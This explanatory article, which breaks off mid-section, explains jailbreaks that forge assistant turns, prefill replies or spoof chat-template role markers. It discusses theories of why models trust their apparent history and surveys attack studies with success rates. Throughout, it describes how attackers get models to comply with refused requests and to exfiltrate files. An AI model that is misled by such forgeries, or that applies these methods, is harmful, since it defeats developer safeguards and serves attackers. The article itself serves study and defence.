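# Fabricated conversation histories and chat-template spoofing in language model jailbreaks

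## How a conversation reaches the model and where a forged turn can enter

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work through the wording of the request. Others barely disguise the request and instead falsify the conversation around it, either by adding a fake reply in which the model seems to have already agreed or by including characters that imitate the markers separating speakers' turns.

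Fabricated conversation histories and chat-template spoofing both depend on how chat systems feed text to a model. These systems combine the provider's instructions, the user's questions, web pages fetched by a program and the model's own earlier answers into one input. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe that input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". Any information about who said what must be part of that stream.

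### Tokens, roles and the chat template

A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and gives each one its number from a fixed vocabulary. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, use the sentence "Tell me a story", which a tokenizer could cut into four tokens. The model converts each number into a learned vector and computes, from the whole sequence, a probability for every token that could come next:

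p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer. The formula depends only on the tokens and their order, and has no term for who wrote them.

A base model, trained only on large collections of text, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. To make a chatbot from such a model, developers wrote the opening of a script. It contained a line about a helpful assistant, then "User:" followed by the question, then "Assistant:" with nothing after it, which made an answer the likely continuation. The labels were ordinary text, so a user could type them too.

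Instruction tuning trains a model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers requests by default. For chat models, the training examples are whole conversations. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public account of how it wants its models to behave, defines the input as a list of messages. The model plays only one participant, the assistant.

Each message has a role that labels its source. OpenAI uses five roles: system for its own messages, developer for the firm that builds an application, user for the end user, assistant for text sampled from the model, and tool for the output of programs such as a code interpreter. Many other systems use a single system role for both the provider's and the developer's instructions. The role also affects what the model should do with the text. According to Ye and colleagues, the user label marks outside text that needs a response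 and may be hostile, the tool label marks material to take into account but never obey, and the assistant label marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue.

A chat template is the fixed set of rules that turns the list of messages into one token sequence. It puts markers around each message to show its role and where it starts and ends. Modern templates build these markers at least partly from reserved tokens, also called special or control tokens. These are vocabulary entries set aside for the template, each with its own number and learned vector. Zhu and colleagues explain that a tokenizer never splits a reserved token or merges it with the text beside it.

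A short conversation from the documentation of Hugging Face, whose open-source library many developers use to run language models, shows the conversion. The message list has three entries. The first has the role user and the content "Hi there!", the next has the role assistant and the content "Nice to meet you!", and the last has the role user and the content "Can I ask a question?". The template turns them into one sequence, written here with OPEN and CLOSE for the two reserved tokens and a slash for each line break:

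OPEN user / Hi there! CLOSE / OPEN assistant / Nice to meet you! CLOSE / OPEN user / Can I ask a question? CLOSE / OPEN assistant

The sequence ends after the word "assistant". Hugging Face calls this final part the "generation prompt", and it serves the same purpose as the bare "Assistant:" in the old scripts. The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software returns the new text as the second reply.

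In this format, only the boundaries are reserved tokens. The words "user" and "assistant" are ordinary vocabulary, and they work as labels because they come directly after an opening marker. Templates differ in how they mark these boundaries. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, uses one reserved token before the role name, another after it, and a third at the end of the turn. A message can also include other fields, such as an addressee. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) gives the example of an assistant message addressed to a Python interpreter, where the role, addressee, content and end-of-turn mark form one string with reserved tokens between the parts.

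### From joined strings to ChatML

Reserved tokens addressed a security problem that developers had already met with plain-text prompts. In 2022, developers prompted GPT-3 by appending whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction. Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a text, could stop translating if the text contained a new instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name prompt injection and compared the attack to SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's username into a line of database code, so a visitor who enters a quotation mark and a command instead of a name can get the database to run the command.

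Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program passes the code and the data separately, and the database software handles the data safely whatever characters it contains. Willison wanted the same for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data, though he did not know how feasible it was.

GPT models had traditionally consumed unstructured text. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced an interface in which ChatGPT models took a sequence of messages with metadata, which the system still rendered as tokens, according to OpenAI's *introducing ChatGPT and whisper apis*. OpenAI called the underlying format Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, and Microsoft provided a guide to it for Azure developers. OpenAI later removed its description of the format from its Python repository, but a GitHub user, edwardzjl (2023), preserved the text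 in *openai's chat markup language*.

That text already discussed injection and gave two ways to write down a conversation. The first is a list that keeps each reserved token as a separate object, apart from the strings that hold people's words, so nothing a user types can become a marker. The second puts markers and words in one string. OpenAI called this the "unsafe raw string" format and warned that it allowed injections from user input, "similar to SQL injections". OpenAI was hopeful about the structured version because ChatML made the source of each piece of text explicit, which offered, in the wording edwardzjl preserved, "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections".

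Willison had become more doubtful by April 2023, when he added a note that a parameterised solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models. In May he rejected the common advice to fence off untrusted text with delimiters such as a row of backticks, writing that "this doesn't work". Whoever writes the untrusted text can usually type the delimiter too.

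The comparison with databases is only partly accurate. A database engine separates data from commands by rules in its code, and an unusual username cannot change those rules. A chat template can guarantee that the reserved tokens appear at the true turn boundaries, but not that the model relies on those tokens alone. The model learns to use them in training, along with every other cue that happened to accompany a change of speaker.

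### Why the client sends the history back

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests. For a follow-up question to make sense, the input has to include the earlier question and answer, so some program has to store them. Many providers leave this to the client, the program that calls their service, and an interface that works this way is called stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full history with each request and to append the model's last response as an assistant message. Google's *Manage application history* also makes the application responsible for storing the history, but it labels the assistant's turns "model".

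In the example above, the client's first request contained one message, "Hi there!". Its next request contained three, and the middle one was the model's greeting, which the client sent back to the server as text. Between the two requests, the client kept the greeting in memory and could edit it.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* attributes this design to scalability. A server that stores no record of the conversation can pass each request to whichever machine is free. Microsoft points out that ChatGPT and Copilot instead keep the conversation on their own servers, so a person typing into their chat windows does not supply the history.

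Developers also have legitimate reasons to change the conversation history. Long conversations can exceed what a model can take in, so Google tells developers to select the relevant parts for each call. A developer may also want to show the model a few sample answers in the desired style, a technique called few-shot prompting. The ChatML documentation recommended putting these samples in system messages with a name field that identified them as an example user or an example assistant, which kept invented replies out of the assistant role. Practice is looser now, and Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write their own.

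### Three ways in

**A forged turn in a genuine assistant slot.** Here the attacker controls the message list. Suppose the client changes the stored greeting to "Nice to meet you! I always answer in rhyme." The template wraps the new greeting in real reserved tokens, as it would have wrapped the old one, so the sequence is well formed. The model may well answer the next question in verse. An attacker can do this through any interface that accepts a history from the client, or by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on a private machine. Someone using a chat website usually cannot edit the list.

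Marker spoofing requires an attacker to control only some text inside one message, such as the user's own message or a web page or email that a tool fetches for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by calling programs). The attacker types an imitation role marker into this text, followed by words in the style of another speaker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modern system's tokenizer breaks the imitation into several ordinary tokens, so the real marker's single reserved token never appears inside the message.

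The true boundaries therefore survive, and the role of any passage can be found by going back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues argue that even a transformer (the standard design of language models) with only two layers could follow this rule. But training need not produce it, because other rules, such as judging by writing style or by anything that looks like a marker, give the right answer almost as often on normal conversations and fail only when someone sets out to mislead. The same researchers found that imitations with both a false marker and a convincing style fooled every model they tested.

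An attacker's imitation markers can become ordinary text or reserved tokens, depending on the server's code. If the server joins the whole conversation into one raw string before tokenizing it, or lets the tokenizer recognise reserved strings inside a user's message, the imitation receives the reserved token's real number. The rule of going back to the last reserved token then gives the wrong answer. If the imitation is complete, the model's input is identical to that of a conversation with an additional message, so the attacker has forged a turn without access to the message list.

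This flaw mainly affects open-weight models that a company hosts for others, because anyone can look up their templates and reserved tokens. Zhu and colleagues consider direct injection through a proprietary model's chatbot infeasible, since outsiders do not have its template or reserved tokens. They add that an API still gives an attacker indirect influence over the markers, because it applies the template to whatever messages the client submits.

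A response prefill resembles a forged turn. The client puts an assistant message last in the list, and the model continues it instead of starting a new one. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the client asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant and begins the reply with "The answer is (", and the model adds the letter C. An earlier forged turn ends with a closing marker in the token sequence, and the model starts a new reply after another speaker's message. A prefill lacks that marker, so the next token has to continue the client's unfinished sentence.

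Providers have treated permission to prefill a reply separately from permission to supply earlier assistant messages. The 2023 ChatML text ruled out completing partial messages for the time being. Anthropic accepts a prefill only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for the others, but still accepts client-written assistant messages earlier in the list.

### A slot is not an author

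OpenAI's definitions say that a message's role "specifies the source", and that the source of an assistant message is the language model. But OpenAI also allows developers to send assistant messages "that were not actually generated by the assistant". These statements conflict unless the role only names a slot in the conversation. The application, not the model, sets the role, so a template can show which slot a text occupied but not who wrote it.

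A language model computes next-token probabilities from the tokens in its context, so two identical token sequences give identical probabilities even if one contains a forged reply. If an attacker forges a reply that the model could have written, training cannot teach the model to detect the forgery from the sequence alone. The model can at best detect content that does not fit, such as an unfamiliar style or a promise it would be unlikely to make. To be certain that a reply is genuine, a system needs evidence from outside the sequence, such as a server record or a cryptographic signature.

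These attacks therefore succeed or fail for different reasons. Imitation markers in ordinary text depend on role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a role other than the one the template assigned to it. A model that tracked the real markers perfectly would be immune to them. A forged turn in a genuine assistant slot involves no role confusion, because the template assigns the text to the assistant and the model treats it as the assistant's. The model is wrong only about who wrote the text, so better separation of roles would not help. Where a server converts typed characters into reserved tokens, the server software needs an ordinary fix.

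A forged assistant reply can influence the model without having the authority of an instruction. OpenAI's ordering of authority gives assistant messages none, and the assistant should not let even its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. By that standard, a forged agreement does not oblige the model to comply. But the attacker only needs the model to treat the forged text as its own work and continue from it, which is the use Ye and colleagues ascribe to the assistant label.

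### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, by the study's own criterion. Studies differ in that criterion, in the unit they count and in what the attacker is able to do, so a rate of 60% in one study and 30% in another does not show which attack is stronger.

Microsoft tried its attack up to five times on each task and counted the task as a success if any try worked, with a manual check of the outputs. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, so an attack that works one time in five scores about 67%.

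The criterion for a successful attack can change even within a paper. Ye and colleagues tested chat models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, where an attack succeeds if the model gives an answer it should have refused. They also ran 100 attacks on an agent summarising a web page, where an attack succeeded if the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. Whether a file was uploaded is a matter of fact, but judges can differ on whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

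Some studies also correct for what the model would have done anyway. To test whether a model gives false user text the same weight as real user text, Edelman and colleagues measured how often it followed a malicious instruction from the actual user and used that rate as a control. In part of AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, Claude Opus 5 followed such instructions 29.7% of the time when they arrived as false user text inside a tool result and 28.6% of the time when the user gave them. The 29.7% success rate alone suggests that the model mostly resists, but its ratio to the control, 103.6%, suggests that the imitation worked as well as real user text. The attacker could also insert any characters into the tool result, without the filtering or escaping that some real tools apply, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk in a particular product.

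## Theories of why a model believes its own apparent history

If someone edits a model's greeting to include a promise to answer in rhyme, the model will tend to rhyme rather than ignore the promise or deny having made it. Researchers have several explanations for this. The model may infer from the history what kind of speaker the assistant is, or it may use the past replies as worked examples of a task. It may also have learned to rely on the assistant's earlier turns because they were almost always genuine in training, or learned from human writing that speakers mostly keep to what they have said.

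Here, a model "believes" its apparent history if its next reply is what we would expect from a speaker who had really said those things, whether or not the model is conscious or holds any conviction.

### The assistant as an inferred character

A base model's training text includes novels, screenplays, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. A model can predict the next line of a dialogue more easily if it infers what kind of person is speaking. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot built on such a model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the dialogue so far, and narrows it as the dialogue grows, rather than committing to one character in advance. They credit this idea to a writer known as janus. Each new line can extend or overwrite the developer's initial description, so a user can steer the chatbot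 into a different role, sometimes without meaning to.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. It proposes that pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about the assistant in a transcript, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Later training gives more weight to the characters who would produce the rewarded answers and less to the others. This still leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation continues to change. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with invented exchanges and tends to grow stronger as the attacker adds more. On this view, those exchanges supply "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

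Written as a formula, the account is:

P(next reply | history) = Σ_c P(c | history) × P(next reply | c, history)

The sum runs over possible characters c. The first factor is the probability of each character given the history, including what the assistant seems to have said. The second is the probability that this character would give a particular reply next. The formula can describe a model's output even if the network contains no explicit list of characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

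On this account, a forged turn changes the character the model infers for the assistant, and that change should affect more than one subject. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect from training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests later expressed a wish to harm humans, presumably because a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. If character inference also explains forged histories, a fake reply agreeing to one kind of request should make the model more likely to agree to unrelated kinds. An effect limited to the forged topic would be evidence against this account.

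Other evidence is harder to interpret. Some strings of near-gibberish make models comply with requests they normally refuse, and Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes a compliant assistant more plausible. They suggest that it exploits a flaw in the model and distorts its portrayal of the assistant, so the reply opens by agreeing. The model then infers that the assistant is complying and continues accordingly. But refusal training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply, which could explain the same continuation without an inference about character. And if any strange output can be explained as a poor portrayal of the right character, few individual outputs can refute the theory.

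### A calculation with and without forgery

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that only two characters are possible, an assistant who refuses a certain kind of request, with a prior probability of 0.99, and one who complies, with a prior of 0.01. The history contains a reply in which the assistant complied. A refusing assistant would have written that reply with probability 0.001, and a compliant one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the reply and divides by the total:

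P(compliant | history) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.00599 ≈ 0.83

One compliant reply in the history raises the probability of the compliant character from 1% to about 83%. If each character responds to the next request with the same probabilities as before, the chance that the model complies rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

A third hypothesis is that someone forged the turn. Its prior is 0.01, subtracted from the prior for the refusing assistant, and a forger would write the compliant reply with probability 0.5.

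| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the past reply | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing assistant, genuine turn | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 8.9% |
| Compliant assistant, genuine turn | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 45.5% |
| Forged turn | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 45.5% |

The probability of the compliant character falls to about 46%. A forged turn is not evidence about the real assistant, so if we assume the assistant behind a forgery is the refusing one, the chance of compliance with the next request drops from 42% to about 23%.

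A model without the forgery hypothesis cannot make this correction, however well it reasons. Its probabilities for the two characters must add up to one, and the reply favours the compliant character by 500 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence also cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

Safety training could instead lower the prior probability of the compliant character. A prior of about 0.0017 would give the same 46% after one forged reply, but a second similar reply would raise the figure above 99%. With the forgery hypothesis, the figure stays below 50% however many such replies the attacker adds, because a forger and a compliant assistant are equally likely to produce each one. Lowering it much further requires evidence that distinguishes the two. If an odd writing style made the reply ten times less likely to come from either genuine assistant, but no less likely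 to come from a forger, the probability of the compliant character would fall to about 9%.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar error in a puzzle with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box with probability ½. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the correct probability is still ½.

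The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, an act that the prize's location did not cause. If θ is the location and a is the chosen box, ordinary conditioning gives P(θ = a | a) = 1, while intervention leaves the belief unchanged, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). In a forged turn, the assistant's character corresponds to the prize's location. Because that character did not cause the words, they are not evidence about it.

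A record can mislead a model even when it is genuine. In the puzzle, the model really did choose the box, but it should not have learned anything from its choice. Ortega and colleagues also stress that applying the remedy requires knowing what caused what, and a transcript does not contain that information. However, they show that training with suitable error signals can teach a system when to treat data as evidence and when to treat it as an intervention.

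### Past replies as examples of the task

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. If the input gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a model will usually supply the French. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as continuing "in the same vein". A chat history has the same structure, with each request paired with a reply. On this account, a forged turn is one more example, and the model continues the pattern without requiring a concept of who the assistant is.

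Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, forged histories to study arithmetic errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

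Accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free but got worse when it contained errors, so the length of the conversation was not the cause. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same root as in-context learning, since in both the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. If so, a larger model would have no particular advantage, because it is better at finding that continuation.

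Two studies expressed this account mathematically, and both arrived at a formula close to the one for characters. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) sum over tasks. Each task starts with a prior, and every example shifts probability towards the tasks that would have produced it. The researchers fitted the resulting curve to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using prompts that followed each model's chat template. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version began with a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but as in the invented calculation, enough examples overcame it, and the probability of unsafe behaviour levelled off at a high value.

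Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. In most comparisons with real models, curves with no Bayesian derivation fitted about as well as the Bayesian curve. The Bayesian curve did best at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%, but that result came from small models trained on artificial data.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, sum over what they call latent concepts, which can be personalities or tasks. For one concept c, its complement c′ and a history x, they write:

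log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the starting belief and the second is the evidence from the conversation. To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 chat-formatted exchanges in which the assistant said whether it would make a given statement, always answering as a particular personality would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The probability of matching answers rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of exchanges increased. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activations towards the personality, the curve shifted as it would if the starting belief had changed. Their mathematical model's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities.

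If past replies matter only as examples, the same requests and replies should teach the task about as well when quoted inside a single user message as when the replies appear in actual assistant turns. A large difference would be evidence against this theory, or at least show that it is incomplete.

Sinha and colleagues also found that the examples had no effect when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier reply in the context was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, had weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever text they were given. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

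### A history that was almost always genuine

The training-distribution account explains why a model would assign a near-zero prior probability to its earlier turns being forged. In most pre-training text, the same person wrote a speaker's successive lines, or the lines were at least meant to fit together. In fine-tuning conversations, the target reply usually follows on from the earlier assistant turns. In reinforcement learning on whole conversations, the model usually generates those earlier turns itself. A model can therefore do well in training without ever treating an assistant turn as written by someone else.

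Parts of this argument appear in several works. Edelman and colleagues use the same form of argument to explain why models rely on role cues that can be imitated. Sinha and colleagues trace self-conditioning to the large share of training spent predicting the next token from the text before it. They also point to exposure bias, an older problem in which a model trained only on correct text never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it exposes a model to its own errors during training and rewards it for correcting them.

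This account treats trust as a learned habit, so different training should change it. The direct test is to add conversations with forged assistant turns to the training data, reward the model for disregarding those turns, and then try new forgeries on other subjects. It would count against the account if the model trusted the new forgeries as much as before, or if models never trained on forged histories could recognise one. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes identified inserted assistant text as foreign, and never flagged an untampered conversation in their main test. But outsiders do not know what Anthropic included in that model's training, so the finding does not show whether the model learned this from forged examples.

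The account explains why a model would not suspect a forged turn, but not what the model does after accepting it. A model could take a past agreement as genuine and still refuse the next request, as a person might after a mistake. The account predicts a second agreement only when combined with parts of the other theories.

### Keeping to what one has said

A model may believe its own apparent history because it has learned to expect speakers to be consistent. In most written dialogue, a character who says she is vegetarian does not order steak a page later. Marks and colleagues observe that people on the internet rarely contradict themselves about simple facts without a reason. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that what a speaker has already said limits what they are likely to say next.

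Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object but, they argue, never selects one. It makes up each answer to fit the ones already given. If the player asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A person in the chatbot's role would check each answer against the object they had chosen, but the chatbot has only the transcript. If a client changed an early "no" to "yes", the chatbot would fit its later answers to the change.

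Consistency with a statement is narrower than continuity of character. A forged reply in which the assistant prefers tea to coffee should affect later remarks about tea and perhaps related subjects, but not the assistant's willingness to break rules. The habit should also apply to everyone in a conversation. Human text would poorly explain why a model kept the assistant's statements consistent but readily let users and fictional characters contradict themselves. And because people change their minds when given a good reason, a sound argument should make a model more likely to abandon an earlier statement than a bare request to reconsider would. Experiments on whether models defend their earlier answers bear on that last prediction.

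Models sometimes contradict themselves, so a habit of consistency evidently does not control every reply. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, opened its answer with "No", and then apologised and said the sum was correct. They attribute this to conflicting expectations about the assistant, who should be knowledgeable but may also tend to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because the model takes them for tricks.

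### Why some trust is useful

A model that rejected everything in its own record could not do much work. The end of a proof depends on the lines before it. A request to shorten the second paragraph refers to text that exists only in an earlier assistant turn. An agent that disregards the record of an email it sent may send it again. Reasoning models depend on the record even within one reply. Ye and colleagues point out that the purpose of reasoning is for the model to rely on it and act on it later.

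A model could do without any part of its record that it can recompute from the user's messages. In the running-total example, a model at turn 100 could look up all one hundred words again and add them from the beginning without using its last total, though this would be slow. A freely chosen name for the hero of a story appears only in the reply that introduced it, so the model cannot recompute it from the user's messages.

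A model that relies on a record can also fail without an attacker if the record is damaged. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model writes out a counter at every step and reads it back at the next. Inserted blocks of text damaged the counter far more than the processing within each step. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason first. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

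In the arithmetic experiment, a model needs its last total to calculate the next one, but it gains nothing from inferring, after a run of wrong totals, that it is a speaker who gets totals wrong. Both inferences depend on the same tokens, so a defence that removed the record to prevent the second would also prevent the first. Similarly, a model helping someone with a long document needs to use what it wrote earlier, but it does not need to treat a past agreement as a reason to agree again.

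### Where the accounts overlap and how to separate them

The accounts overlap. Bigelow and colleagues' latent concepts include both personalities and tasks, so a good fit to their curve supports character inference and in-context learning equally. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to in-context learning, but also describe it as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". The character formula can accommodate consistency because its second factor depends on the history as well as the character. The training-distribution account explains why forgery is missing from the hypotheses, and this explanation works equally well whether the hypotheses are characters or tasks.

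Researchers could test these theories by putting identical exchanges in genuine assistant turns, in a user's message and in a document returned by a tool. In-context learning predicts similar effects in all three. Character inference predicts the largest effect in the assistant's turns, because another speaker's compliance is weaker evidence of how this assistant behaves. Consistency predicts that commitments bind the speaker who made them, so a statement moved into the user's turn should constrain what the model expects from the user. Role confusion can make the result ambiguous, because the model may treat text in a user's message as its own. The experiment therefore needs a separate measure of whose text the model takes it to be.

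A model may treat text as its own partly because of its style. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning in user messages, then had another model rewrite it to remove the target model's characteristic phrasing while keeping the argument. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. If the argument alone had persuaded the models, the rewriting should have mattered little. Because the forgeries were outside the assistant's turns, the result is more about how a model comes to treat text as its own than about what it does afterward. Wang and colleagues altered text inside the assistant's turns and found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign. Whether the model returned to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the text contradicted its preferences. A theory of why models believe their apparent history therefore has to explain both responses, since a model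 can abandon a forged position without reporting a forgery.

Adding turns does little to distinguish character inference from in-context learning, because both predict that compliance rises with the number of turns. If the added turns repeat a single commitment, consistency predicts that the first should produce most of the effect and the repetitions should add little. If a model gave real weight to the possibility that its history was forged, its compliance should level off well short of full, even after a very long history, as in the invented calculation.

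Changing the subject between the forged turns and the next request would better separate character from consistency as explanations. The forged turns could show an assistant willingly ignoring a rule about the format of its answers, and the next request could concern an unrelated rule. If the forged turns also make the model more likely to break the unrelated rule, it has probably inferred something general about the speaker. If they affect only formatting, a narrower commitment or a learned task is the better explanation.

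Another test would be to state truthfully in the system message that a developer wrote the earlier assistant turns as samples. Under the in-context learning account, this notice should change little because the samples still show the task, whereas under the character inference account it should remove much of their influence because they would no longer be evidence about the assistant. Marks and colleagues report a similar effect in training, where models that learned from the same insecure code did not become broadly malicious if the user's prompt had asked for insecure code. The notice would also help show whether a model lacks the forgery hypothesis altogether or has it and rarely finds a reason to use it, a question the training-distribution account leaves open.

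## Attack experiments with invented assistant replies

Researchers who build attacks usually test whether a fabricated conversation history makes a model do something it would otherwise refuse. Their forgeries range from one short reply to several hundred exchanges. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced, so the success rates are not estimates for current systems. Comparing two conditions on the same old model can still help explain why a forgery works.

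### A single forged offer

In March 2025, Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft described the Context Compliance Attack, which needs only one invented reply. The forged assistant message begins with a brief remark on a sensitive subject, followed by a statement of willingness to say more and a yes-or-no question offering specific content that the model would normally withhold. The attacker accepts the offer in the next message.

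A harmless equivalent would involve a book club's assistant that is instructed never to reveal endings. In the forged reply, the assistant mentions a detective novel, says it can discuss any part of the plot, and asks whether the reader wants to know who did it. The reader then sends the message "Yes".

Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, from weapon-making instructions to a profane rant about inflation. A task counted as a success if any of five tries worked. Both Llama 3.1 models completed all 11 tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed six, and the two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the table, completed none. Most successes came on the first try, though explicit sexual content took up to five tries on some models.

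Microsoft does not explain why Llama 2 resisted the attack, or report how often the models completed the same tasks when asked directly. It is safe to assume they would have refused to give the weapon instructions. But a model may well write a profane rant or a fight scene on request, so success on those two tasks does not necessarily mean that the forgery overcame a refusal.

The attack gives the assistant an apparent commitment and also moves the request out of the user's message, which now contains little more than the word "yes". *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that malicious instructions trigger harmful responses more readily in the assistant's text than in the user's, because safety training examples usually place them in the user's. A model could therefore accept the forged offer because its training included few refusals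 of requests in that position, even if the apparent commitment had no effect. Microsoft's main remedy, storing or signing the history on the server, would work under either explanation.

Microsoft observed that once a model had given restricted information on one subject, it often became more willing to discuss related subjects, sometimes in other categories. Character inference predicts this kind of spread. However, Microsoft gives no figures for it, and by then the history contained a real compliant reply as well as the forged one.

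### Forged agreement with and without a disguise

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about 24 demographic groups on 16 topics, putting each statement to the model three times. They then used an API to add two invented earlier exchanges in which the assistant agreed with statements on the same topic. Average agreement by Vicuna, an open chat model built on Llama 2, rose from 7% to 69%.

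In the rest of their study, Wei and colleagues gave the attacker less access. The attacker could write only one user message and had to put the invented conversation inside it, with made-up labels for the speakers. To check whether a model treated the invented conversation as real history, they first held a genuine exchange with it, then injected a different one and asked the model to repeat its own last message. They counted a success if the answer contained more than half of the invented message's tokens and less than half of the genuine one's. With the best set of labels, the attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 in 98 of 100 trials.

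The jailbreak tests used at least 100 questions per experiment, drawn from a set of 520 harmful ones. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "sorry" or "I can't". The tests compared attacks with and without an invented exchange in which the assistant accepted the user's request.

| Attack | Vicuna-7b | InternLM-7b | Gemma-2-9b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-3-8b |
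|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| The same, with forged acceptance | 66% | 83% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Sensitive words disguised | 77% | 95% | 62% | 68% | 84% |
| The same, with forged acceptance | 85% | 98% | 75% | 93% | 96% |

A fabricated assistant reply agreeing to the request was enough to overcome refusals in Vicuna and InternLM. On the other three models, it had no effect until the researchers also disguised the sensitive words in the request. The disguise alone raised the success rate on Llama-3-8b to 84%, and the fabricated reply added 12 points. The study's highest success rates, up to 98%, are therefore mostly due to the disguise on the more resistant models, although the fabricated reply still added a substantial 25 points on Llama-2-13b.

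Adding more forged compliance could weaken an attack. When Wei and colleagues added invented examples of harmful answers to the forged acceptance, the undisguised attack's success rate on Vicuna-7b fell from 66% to 37%. They suggest that the examples themselves contained enough harmful content to prompt a refusal.

### Forging several parts of a conversation

Meng and colleagues built longer false histories and tested them on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their three benchmarks contained 520, 330 and 100 harmful requests. They used two versions of LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels a response safe or unsafe, to determine whether each attack had worked.

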